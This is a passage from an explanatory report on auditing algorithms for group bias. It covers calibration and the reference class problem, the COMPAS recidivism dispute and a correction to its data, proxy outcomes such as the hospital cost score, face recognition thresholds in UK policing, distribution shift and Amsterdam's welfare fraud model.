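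Comparisons between combinations of race and sex also need a baseline. In 69.9% of the cases where a method in Tomar's simulations narrowed a gap by race or by sex by at least a point, either the gap between combinations widened or accuracy for the worst-off combination fell. Two runs of an unmodified model with different seeds met the same criteria 55.0% of the time. Almost all of the difference between these rates came from one method, which adjusts cut-offs separately for each group, mostly because it made predictions less accurate for everyone. It cut accuracy by 13.3 points both overall and for the worst-off combination.

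### One score, several probabilities

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration also depends on how groups are defined, because everyone belongs to many groups and a score calibrated for one pair of them may be miscalibrated for another. Hu is replying to philosophers such as Brian Hedden, who defend calibration on the ground that a calibrated score means the same thing about a person whichever group they belong to.

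In Hu's example, an algorithm gives a risk score of 8 to equal numbers of people of each combination of race, age and sex. One of them is Emily, a white woman aged 20. These are the shares of people with her score who have the predicted outcome:

| Group to which Emily belongs | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

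The figure is also 80% for Black people and for people aged 35, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. It is not calibrated by sex, because 92.5% of the men who scored 8 have the outcome. An auditor who checked only race and age would report that an 8 means an 80% risk for everyone. For Emily, an 8 could equally mean a 67.5% or 70% risk, depending on which group we put her in.

Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem, and it dates back to the nineteenth-century logician John Venn. Choosing the narrowest group doesn't solve it, because each added detail shrinks the group until it contains only Emily, who either has the outcome or doesn't. Computer scientists can calibrate a score for many overlapping groups at once, which can make predictions more accurate. But no imperfect score can be calibrated for every group, for the same reason that Kearns and colleagues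 couldn't demand equal treatment for every group. Hu adds that anyone who knew the right group for each person could look up that group's risk and wouldn't need the assurance that calibration is supposed to give.

One reply is to restrict the claim to groups that matter socially. The philosopher Benjamin Eva imagines an algorithm that rates drivers by credit record alone, scoring good records at 5% and bad ones at 10%. Younger drivers have an accident rate of 3.75% whatever their credit. Among older drivers, the rate is 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad credit. Compared with younger drivers who have the same score, older drivers are therefore safer if their credit is good and more dangerous if it is bad. Over all credit records, both age groups have the same average score and the same accident rate, and Eva concludes that the algorithm treats neither age group unfairly. Hu objects that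 an older driver with good credit still gets the same score as a riskier younger driver and gains nothing from the leniency shown to older drivers with bad credit.

Findings about groups still hold under Hu's argument. In the example, 80% of white people and 80% of Black people who scored 8 have the outcome. But it doesn't follow that the score gives Emily's own risk, or that the algorithm can be called calibrated without qualification. Hu extends the point to any group statistic used to judge how a system treated one person.

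### What "race" and "sex" stand for

So far, this report has treated groups as sets of people who share a recorded label. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that such labels misrepresent what race and sex are. They discuss a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were admitted, a selection ratio of 0.795, just under four-fifths. The gap vanished within individual departments. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

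Many researchers analyse such cases with causal diagrams. An arrow from sex to admission represents direct discrimination, and a separate path runs from sex through choice of department to admission. To separate the two effects, the analyst imagines changing one path and leaving the other as it is. This assumes that sex would remain the same thing without its connection to department choice.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the expectation that men do mathematics is part of what it is to be a man in our society, not something that "sex on its own" separately causes. They compare sex with being Catholic. Sunday Mass, the Pope and belief in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, so it makes little sense to ask what effect being Catholic has apart from them. An individual Catholic may skip Mass, but if all Catholics gave it up, the religion itself would be different. The Stanford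 Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the idea to an algorithm that learns that mathematics graduates make good programmers. On this view, the algorithm takes sex into account even though it never sees applicants' sex.

Others think auditors can isolate race and sex well enough. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger argues that causal analysis still works if it concerns the signals of race or sex. An experimenter can change the name on a job application, for example, and leave the rest alone. Fabian Beigang proposes comparing matched pairs of people who are alike in everything relevant except group membership. His method assumes that none of the matched traits is part of what race or sex is. If income partly constitutes race, matching Black and white loan applicants on income removes some of what the auditor meant to study.

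An auditor can report Berkeley's figures accurately without settling this dispute, because the university-wide gap and the near-equality within departments are both facts about the same decisions. The departmental rates are evidence about whether admissions staff favoured men among their applicants. The university-wide rates also reflect how many places each department had and who felt encouraged to apply there. Calling either set of rates "the effect of sex" requires a view about what sex includes.

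There are still reasons to prefer some groupings to others. Barocas and colleagues observe that auditors usually choose groups that are already disadvantaged, because a further disparity may compound existing injustice. Eva likewise holds that some groups matter for fairness because of their social, political and economic history. Sorting applicants by whether their surnames have an odd number of letters might also produce a gap, but no landlord, employer or court treats people differently on that basis, so the gap wouldn't add to any other disadvantage. Existing disadvantage is a good reason to report results by race and sex, but it is a fact about society rather than the software. Reporting only by the familiar groups can also miss others whom a system treats badly, such as the young defendants in the COMPAS records.

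The reason for choosing a group also affects how an auditor should label its members. If the harm comes from how strangers react to a face, perceived race is the relevant label, even for people who describe themselves differently. If it comes from a family's long exclusion from housing and credit, asking people about their background is better than judging from a photograph.

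## How much does the result depend on the outcome, the error measure and the cut-off?

Two auditors can agree on the groups and on everyone's label but still disagree about which errors to count. The standard example is COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, without using race as an input. Courts in many parts of the United States use it when they decide on bail, sentences and parole.

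### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and looked up which of them had a new arrest within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the journalists treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. They did so because the maker's own guide told practitioners that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. The counts were:

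| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of the Black defendants (805 of 1,795) had a medium or high score, against 23% of the white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those with a new arrest, the opposite error, a low score, was more common for white defendants (48%) than for Black defendants (28%). ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

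Northpointe (now called Equivant), the maker of COMPAS, replied by grouping defendants by score instead of by outcome. Among those with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% of white defendants (505 of 854) had a new arrest. This share is called the positive predictive value (PPV). By this measure, COMPAS warnings were about equally reliable for both groups, and if anything slightly more reliable for Black defendants. The gap was larger among defendants with a low score, where 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants had a new arrest. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had left out overall accuracy, which was 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants.

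Both sides used a data set with a mistake in it, as Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, discovered. ProPublica's arrest records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody who got a score after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped these later defendants if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. That left 998 people in the data who should not have been there, all of them with a new arrest, and raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. The correction changes some of the disputed figures and not others:

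| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

Correcting the mistake can't change the false positive rates, because they are calculated only from people without a new arrest. It hardly changes the false negative rates either, because the 998 extra people had low scores about as often as the other defendants with a new arrest. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. Northpointe's defence is slightly weaker, because the gap in PPV grows from 4 points to 6, and about half of the warnings about white defendants turn out to be wrong. Northpointe had used ProPublica's file without noticing the mistake, as had many of the researchers who made it a standard data set for testing fairness methods.

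### Why the two measures conflict

Some algebra shows why COMPAS could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Of these, pN have the outcome, and the system flags a share TPR of them (the true positive rate), which gives TPR × pN true positives. True positives make up a share PPV of everyone flagged, so for each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives

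FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Two groups with the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same true positive rate (TPR) can still have different false positive rates because their base rates differ. Suppose PPV and TPR are both 0.6 in two groups of 1,000 people, and the base rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The false positive rate is then 40% in the first group (200 of 500 people without the outcome) and about 27% in the second (160 of 600).

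| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 400 |
| True positives | 300 | 240 |
| False positives | 200 | 160 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 160 of 600 = 26.7% |

The system could equalise the false positive rates only if one of the other measures became unequal between the groups. To lower the first group's rate to 26.7% while keeping PPV at 0.6, it could identify only 40% of the people with the outcome in that group, compared with 60% in the other.

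The formula, applied to ProPublica's counts, splits the COMPAS gap into three factors. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates multiplies this ratio by 1.63, the difference in true positive rates (72% against 52%) by 1.38, and the higher PPV for Black defendants by 0.85. Unequal base rates explain a good deal of the gap directly. They may also explain part of the difference in true positive rates, but that depends on how risk is distributed within each group as well as on the group's average risk.

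The conflict appears even without a cut-off. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every outcome perfectly. The conditions are that the score is calibrated in each group, that people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and that people without the outcome do too.

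The result follows in a few lines. If scores are calibrated, then the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. Then

p = px + (1 − p)y, and so p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y.

If x and y are the same in two groups but p is not, both equations can hold only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. The college's dropout software from the earlier example is calibrated in both groups, but their base rates are 50% and 40%. As expected, among students who stayed, the average score was 0.38 for first-generation students and 0.30 for the others.

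Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates each defendant's risk unaided.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, gives the example of guessing who is over six feet tall from the length of their stride. A stride of a given length implies the same probability of being tall for men and women, but more men than women are over six feet, and men take longer strides. In Long's figures, among people who are not over six feet, the method wrongly picks out 40 of 80 men (50%) and 20 of 100 women (20%). Long argues that unequal false positive rates are no sign of unfairness, but whether that is right depends on what fairness requires. The example involves no prejudice,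 and it shows that a gap of this kind is poor evidence that a method treats similar people differently.

### What the outcome stands for

Every figure in the COMPAS dispute is based on arrests, although courts want to know about crimes. ProPublica counted new offences that led to a jail booking, and left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. COMPAS predicts violent crime with a separate score, which showed a similar pattern by race, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. But in both groups, about four out of five warnings of violence were wrong.

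An arrest is a proxy outcome, and proxies can create or hide a disparity. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people each contain 400 who commit a crime. A tool flags 240 of those 400 and 120 of the other 600 in each group, so it treats the groups identically. But the police arrest 80% of the offenders in group A and only 50% in group B, whether or not the tool flagged them, and never arrest innocent people.

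| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, counting crimes | 120 of 600 = 20% | 120 of 600 = 20% |
| False positive rate, counting arrests | 168 of 680 = 25% | 240 of 800 = 30% |
| PPV, counting arrests | 192 of 360 = 53% | 120 of 360 = 33% |

An auditor with only arrest records would conclude that the tool is too harsh on group B, the group that police watch less closely. A developer who then recalibrated the scores to match arrests would raise them for group A and lower them for group B, introducing a difference the original tool didn't have.

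The best-known real case involves a commercial score that American hospitals use to choose patients for a programme of extra help with complicated illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically.

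The developer had built the score to predict the cost of a patient's care, on the plausible assumption that sicker people cost more. The score showed little racial disparity when measured against cost, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. It did show a disparity when measured against illness. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a score that accurately predicted cost made them appear healthier than they were. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of the patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

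They also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% when a model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions. The number of recorded conditions is also a proxy, because an illness enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. If Black patients were also less likely to get a diagnosis, the real gap in health was larger than the measured gap.

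Whether cost stands for illness, or arrest for crime, is a question of construct validity, which is whether a recorded quantity represents the concept people use it to measure. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, trace the idea to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that the question arises whenever we interpret a test as measuring something we can't measure directly. Branford and Kraft also break the problem into steps. Someone must first turn a loose everyday concept into a precise definition for some purpose, and can then design an instrument and check it against that definition. In the hospital case, the instrument fit its definition well, but the developer had already made the mistake of defining "needs more care" as "will cost more".

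Tests of bias can have the same fault. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for language models, in which more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or none at all, and slightly under half had no argument or evidence that they measured it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked for this problem by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order.

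One of the benchmarks, BBQ, tests for social stereotypes with short questions. In one, the model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be bad at reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that ranking models by BBQ accuracy gave results closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. The average correlation with the reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish when they release a model.

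In another benchmark, models predict from a list of attributes whether a person earns more than $50,000, and any difference in predictions by race or sex counts against the model. A model whose predictions reflect actual income inequality more accurately may therefore get a worse bias score.

These correlations give an auditor a reason to look at the questions before accepting the label on the result. They don't prove that either benchmark is invalid. "Bias" may cover several largely unrelated things, in which case good tests of it would disagree, and general ability may raise scores on almost every benchmark.

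### Moving the cut-off

ProPublica also repeated its analysis with a stricter cut-off, counting only scores of 8 or more as predictions of reoffending. The false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap shrank from 21 percentage points to 11, but the ratio between the rates grew from about two to about three.

Face recognition shows the effect of a cut-off more clearly, because operators can change it. The software compares two photographs, gives them a similarity score, and returns only the faces that score above a threshold the operator sets. British police search the Police National Database in this way about 25,000 times a month, using pictures from sources such as CCTV or doorbell cameras. The database holds around 19 million photographs of people in custody.

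The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the software behind these searches, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The laboratory reused photographs of 401 actors, extras and police cadets, which the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 to test a different product, and mixed them with about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by sex and ethnicity. It then ran 3,513 searches for people in this collection and 3,914 for people who were not. Any face that the software returns when searching for someone who is not in the collection is a false positive.

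| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives at threshold 0.8 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| False positives at threshold 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct person found at threshold 0.9 | 91% | 98% | 87% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the software produced false positives far more often for Black and Asian people than for white people. At 0.9 this gap disappeared, but the software missed more correct matches, at rates that differed between groups. With no threshold, it ranked the correct person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so the groups could hardly differ on that measure. But a search without a threshold always returns someone, so every search for a person not in the collection would produce a false positive, regardless of group.

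The two kinds of error also affect different people. A missed match means police fail to identify the person in the picture. A false positive does not affect that person, as the laboratory points out, but it can bring someone else in the database under suspicion.

Most of the gap between Black and white people at the 0.8 cut-off came from women. The false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The white rate of 0.04% is very uncertain, because even 0.04% of all 3,914 searches would be fewer than two false positives. Any claim that one group's rate is a hundred times another's therefore depends on very few false positives, but the difference of several percentage points is better supported.

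Officials described this same test quite differently. The Home Office said in its *Summary* (2025) that the algorithm was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, referred to "historical bias in the algorithm" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Police and crime commissioners wrote of "a concerning in-built bias" in the *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, by Preston, Lowe and colleagues. The Home Office was describing the system at particular settings, while the others seem to have meant the model.

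Police had already tried a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024 and ordered an increase that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the police chiefs reversed the order the following month. Neither they nor the Home Office would tell the journalists which threshold police now use. It is probably below 0.9, because the Home Office's summary puts the share of correct matches found at the police's threshold above 99%, compared with only 91.9% at 0.9 in the laboratory's test.

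An earlier test by the same laboratory, published in 2023, found a similar pattern in a different product, which London's Metropolitan Police uses to scan crowds. At a threshold of 0.6 or above, false positives didn't differ significantly by race, age or sex, as the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy noted. At 0.58 and 0.56, significantly more Black people than Asian or white people had false positives, according to the laboratory's report as quoted by Computer Weekly.

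"No significant difference" at a high threshold is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a stricter threshold leaves fewer false positives to compare and so makes a test less likely to detect any remaining gap. Finding no false positives in 3,914 searches is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08%, or higher if we account for the laboratory's use of several pictures of each person. Larger databases also produce more false matches. In the 2023 test, the software made one false match per 60,000 people with a watchlist of 1,000 faces, and one per 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. The national database is about a hundred times the size of the collection in the 2025 test, so a threshold that gave no false positives in the laboratory may well give some in police work.

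Cognitec told the trade publication Biometric Update that later versions of its software have much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with no significant variation between groups. That claim, too, is about the algorithm at particular thresholds.

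Disparities in face recognition extend beyond one old product. The US standards institute NIST regularly tests software that checks whether two photographs show the same person. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the leading products had changed in the September 2026 results, but that differences between demographic groups persisted.

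Britain's police inspectorate found in November 2026 that the facial recognition algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) adds that some investigators did not know they had to treat a match as a lead, not evidence. The government had announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog earlier that month (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

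### Does dependence on the measure make a disparity unreal?

A sceptic might argue that the disparities in these cases are artefacts of auditing, because bias in the software itself wouldn't depend on the auditor's choices. COMPAS looks unequal when judged by false positive rate but nearly equal when judged by predictive value. The hospital's score looks fair when checked against cost but not when checked against illness. The face software has a gap in false positives at one threshold and none at another.

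The fact that a disparity depends on the choice of error measure doesn't show that it isn't intrinsic. ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures come from the same eight counts, and all of them are true together. Similarly, one box can be taller than another but lighter. Which is "bigger" depends on whether we measure height or mass, but the boxes still have both, and mass is still intrinsic. A system can likewise have a gap in one rate and none in another. There is therefore no single quantity called "the disparity", and any claim that a system is or isn't biased has to specify the measure.

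Changing the outcome works a little differently, because it compares the same scores with a different set of facts. The hospital's score tracked cost equally well in both groups and also understated the illness of Black patients, but only the second fact bears on who needs extra care. Several measures can all be accurate without all being relevant to the question, and a vendor who can choose among them after seeing the results can usually find a flattering one.

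The cut-off is a harder case, because changing it changes the decisions themselves. If "the system" includes its threshold, then the face software at 0.8 and at 0.9 is two systems, and one can have a gap that the other lacks. But both use the same model. In the laboratory's test, that model gave scores above 0.8 to pictures of the wrong person much more often when the search was for a Black woman than when it was for a white person. That remains true of its scores on those photographs whichever threshold the police choose. Similarly, a rope's strength is the same whether it is holding a light load or a heavy one, even though we describe that strength by the loads it can hold. An auditor can likewise describe a model by the gap it would produce at every threshold, instead of picking one.

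Results vary with the measure, but that doesn't rule out a disparity being intrinsic to an AI system. The formula for false positive rates is a stronger objection. Its first factor, p/(1 − p), where p is a group's base rate, depends on the defendants and the police who arrest them, not on the software. With PPV and TPR both at 0.6, the same software could produce a 13-point gap between two groups' false positive rates when their base rates are 50% and 40%, and no gap when their base rates are equal.

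## What happens when the same system is tested on different people?

A group's false positive rate depends on how its members are spread across the whole range of scores, not just on its base rate. That spread varies from place to place, and it can vary enough to reverse a disparity between groups without any change to the model.

### One model in two cities

Suppose housing agencies in two cities buy copies of a model that predicts which tenants will fall behind on their rent. Every tenant gets a score of 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7, and the agencies flag those who score 0.7. The scores are calibrated for both groups of tenants, A and B: 10% of those who score 0.1 fall behind, 40% of those who score 0.4, and 70% of those who score 0.7. In city 1, the shares of group A at the three scores are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the shares of group B are 20%, 30% and 50%. With 1,000 tenants in each group, the counts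 are:

| Score | A: fall behind | A: keep up | B: fall behind | B: keep up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 450 | 20 | 180 |
| 0.4 | 120 | 180 | 120 | 180 |
| 0.7 (flagged) | 140 | 60 | 350 | 150 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 490 | 510 |

In city 1, the false positive rate is 8.7% in group A (60 of 690) and 29.4% in group B (150 of 510). In city 2, the two groups' shares are swapped, so the rate is 29.4% in group A and 8.7% in group B. An auditor would therefore report a gap of 21 points against group B in city 1 and against group A in city 2. In a third city, where the shares in both groups are 35%, 30% and 35%, each group has a rate of 17.5% (105 of 600), so there is no gap.

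A tenant with a given record gets the same score in all three cities, and the score means the same thing. Of the tenants who score 0.7, 30% keep up with their rent, and these are the false positives. Group B has more false positives in city 1 because more of its members there have records that predict arrears.

The gap does not depend on the sizes of the groups. If a share π of the tenants in city 1 belongs to group B, the agency flags 20 + 30π percent of all tenants. This overall rate rises from 20% to 50% as group B grows, but the rate within each group stays the same. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) uses this relationship to define a system as fair if its overall rate stays the same whatever the proportions of the groups. It proves that the largest possible change in the overall rate equals the gap between the groups'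 rates, here 30 points. The guarantee covers any proportions at the time of use, but it assumes that the members of each group still resemble those in the original data, which is not true across the two cities.

The gender gap in Berkeley's 1970s admissions figures can reverse in a similar way. Buyl and De Bie's *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) recalculates the acceptance rates for a selection of departments as if men and women had applied to each department in the same proportions. Women then have the higher overall rate, although each department's rates have not changed.

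### When the best possible predictor is still unequal

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) rule out the explanation that the two-city model is simply a poor one by studying the best predictor that the available information allows. For each record, this predictor gives the true share of people with that record who have the outcome. The researchers then work out which measures would be equal for two groups, depending on how the groups differ.

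Under covariate shift, the groups have different records, but the same record implies the same risk in both, as in the two cities. Under outcome shift, the groups have similar records, but the same record implies a different risk in each because something unrecorded also affects the outcome. For example, tenants with equal incomes might differ in whether they have relatives who can lend them a month's rent.

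Label shift and presentation shift apply when the outcome produces the record, as a disease produces a shadow on an X-ray. Under label shift, the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both, while under presentation shift it is equally common in both groups but looks different in each.

The table shows what each situation guarantees. "Equal calibration" means that people with the same score have the same risk, whichever group they are in. "Equal error rates" means that both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

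| Difference between groups | Best predictor without group membership | Best predictor with group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Equal calibration | Equal calibration |
| Outcome shift | Neither | Equal calibration |
| Label shift | Equal error rates | Equal calibration |
| Presentation shift | Neither | Equal calibration |

A made-up example of label shift shows why the entries differ. Suppose half of group A and a tenth of group B have a disease, and in both groups a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of people who have it and 10% of people who don't. A model that isn't given group membership flags every X-ray with a shadow, so its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 10% in both groups. But with 1,000 people in each group, 400 of the 450 people flagged in group A have the disease (89%), compared with 80 of the 170 flagged in group B (47%).

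A model that is given each person's group can take this into account. It gives a person from group B with a shadow a score of 0.47, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it flags no one in group B. It makes slightly fewer mistakes in that group than the model that flags every shadow (100 instead of 110), and its scores are now calibrated for each group. But its true positive rate is zero in group B and 80% in the other group.

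None of these situations guarantees equality on every measure, even with unlimited data and a faultless model. Unequal error rates are therefore weak evidence that a developer did a bad job. Pfohl and colleagues restrict the argument to cases where accurate prediction serves everyone's interests and the recorded outcome is the right one to predict. The hospital cost score, for example, would not meet these conditions.

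The theory was tested on simulated populations of 70,000 people, with 50,000 for training and 20,000 for testing. Giving models each person's group improved their predictions, except under covariate shift and in a case where the records alone were almost enough to identify the group. Models given the group were calibrated for both groups every time.

Pfohl and colleagues also used California census records, for which the true causal structure is unknown. One task was to predict whether each of about 950,000 people earned more than $50,000, as 20% of Hispanic people and 50% of white people did. Another was to predict which of about 730,000 people on low incomes had public health insurance. The share who had it ranged from 29% of Asian people to 51% of Black people. On the income task, differences in age, education, occupation and other recorded facts explained much of the variation in performance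 between racial and ethnic groups, and adding a person's group to the model's inputs helped little. On the insurance task, gaps generally remained after they weighted the population to match each group's records, and adding a person's group improved predictions for nearly every group. People with the same records evidently had different chances of being on public insurance, depending on their race or ethnicity.

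An auditor who saw only unequal performance in both tasks couldn't have distinguished these situations. In the income task, the gap would probably shrink considerably in a state where the groups had more similar jobs and schooling. The insurance gap might not, because it also reflects something the records leave out.

### People missing from the data

So far, the people tested have been a representative sample of some population, even if not the one at the next site. Selection bias, which arises when some kinds of people are more likely than others to enter the data, is harder to deal with.

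By Bayes' rule, the odds of the outcome among people in the data are

odds in the data = true odds × Pr(included | outcome) / Pr(included | no outcome),

where each term refers to people with a particular record in a particular group. In one of the simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, the data include 80% of people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of those with the outcome in one group and 25% in the other. Consider people whose true risk is 50%, so that their true odds are 1. Their odds in the data are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 in one group and 0.25/0.8 = 0.3125 in the other, which correspond to risks of 38% and 24%. A model that fits the data perfectly will learn these two figures and understate the risk in both groups, by different amounts.

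Testing the model on more records from the same source won't reveal the error, because those records went through the same selection. In the test data, 38% and 24% of these people do have the outcome. Better statistical methods can't reveal the error either, because a population with true risks of 38% and 24%, and nobody missing, could have produced exactly the same file. To tell whether selection produced these figures, an auditor needs outside information, such as an account of how people came to be in the records or a second sample gathered in another way.

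Some kinds of selection do less damage. If the chance of inclusion depends only on a person's record and group, the ratio in the formula is 1, and the best predictor that uses the group remains correct for everyone, though false positive rates may still change because the mix of people does. If inclusion depends only on the outcome, the ratio is the same for everyone. In another simulation it was 2, which turns a true risk of 50% into 67% in both groups. The scores are then wrong, but people with equal scores still have equal risks.

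ProPublica's COMPAS file had selection bias because it was missing defendants who were screened late. The dates in the records revealed the mistake, but auditors often don't have such a clue.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications the city should investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes unannounced, so a wrong flag is itself a burden. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and excluded gender, nationality and age from its inputs, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city chose to measure fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged.

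Past investigations are a selected set of cases. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an analysis that the journalists designed and the city ran on its own data. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on benefits.

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

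The developers then retrained the model, giving more weight to Western nationals and less to others among past cases that had deserved investigation, and doing the reverse among cases that had not. On the 2021–22 applications, the gap by nationality almost vanished. The city reported in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

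In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the retrained model in a live pilot. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look. The city stopped the pilot that November.

The original model produced a gap against non-Dutch applicants, and the city retrained it before the pilot, which showed a gap against Dutch applicants. Because these results come from different models, the relevant comparison is between the retrained model's two tests. The first showed near equality by nationality, and the pilot showed a gap. The pilot involved different applicants, and their cases were also judged differently because the investigations now had real consequences. The city admitted that deciding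 which cases were "investigation worthy" had always been partly subjective.

Chance may have contributed too. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. If the rate for women were 22% higher, the difference would be 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so a 95% confidence interval would just include zero. Lighthouse Reports adds that the city couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran the analysis.

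When the city tested the caseworkers whom Smart Check was meant to replace, it found that they had also wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The match with the pilot could be a coincidence, or something in the applications or in how investigators judge them could produce this pattern whether a caseworker or the model does the screening. Either way, the city had good evidence that its model was nearly fair by nationality for the applicants of 2021–22, but that evidence poorly predicted the model's results for the applicants of 2023.

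### The dispute over chest X-rays

Researchers have had a similar argument about chest X-rays, with far more data. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models to recognise X-rays labelled "no finding", meaning no sign of disease. They used three public collections from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Bethesda, first separately and then combined, with 707,626 images from 129,819 patients in total. A false positive here is an ill patient whom the model classifies as healthy, and whose treatment might be delayed as a result.

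In the Boston collection, the false positive rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in the Stanford collection and in the combined one. In the Bethesda collection, however, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. The Bethesda hospital admits only people with an illness its researchers are studying, and its test data included very few patients over 80.

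Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also found that the groups with more missed illness generally had fewer false alarms, and took this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis. If the models had merely been less accurate for these groups, both kinds of error should have been more common.

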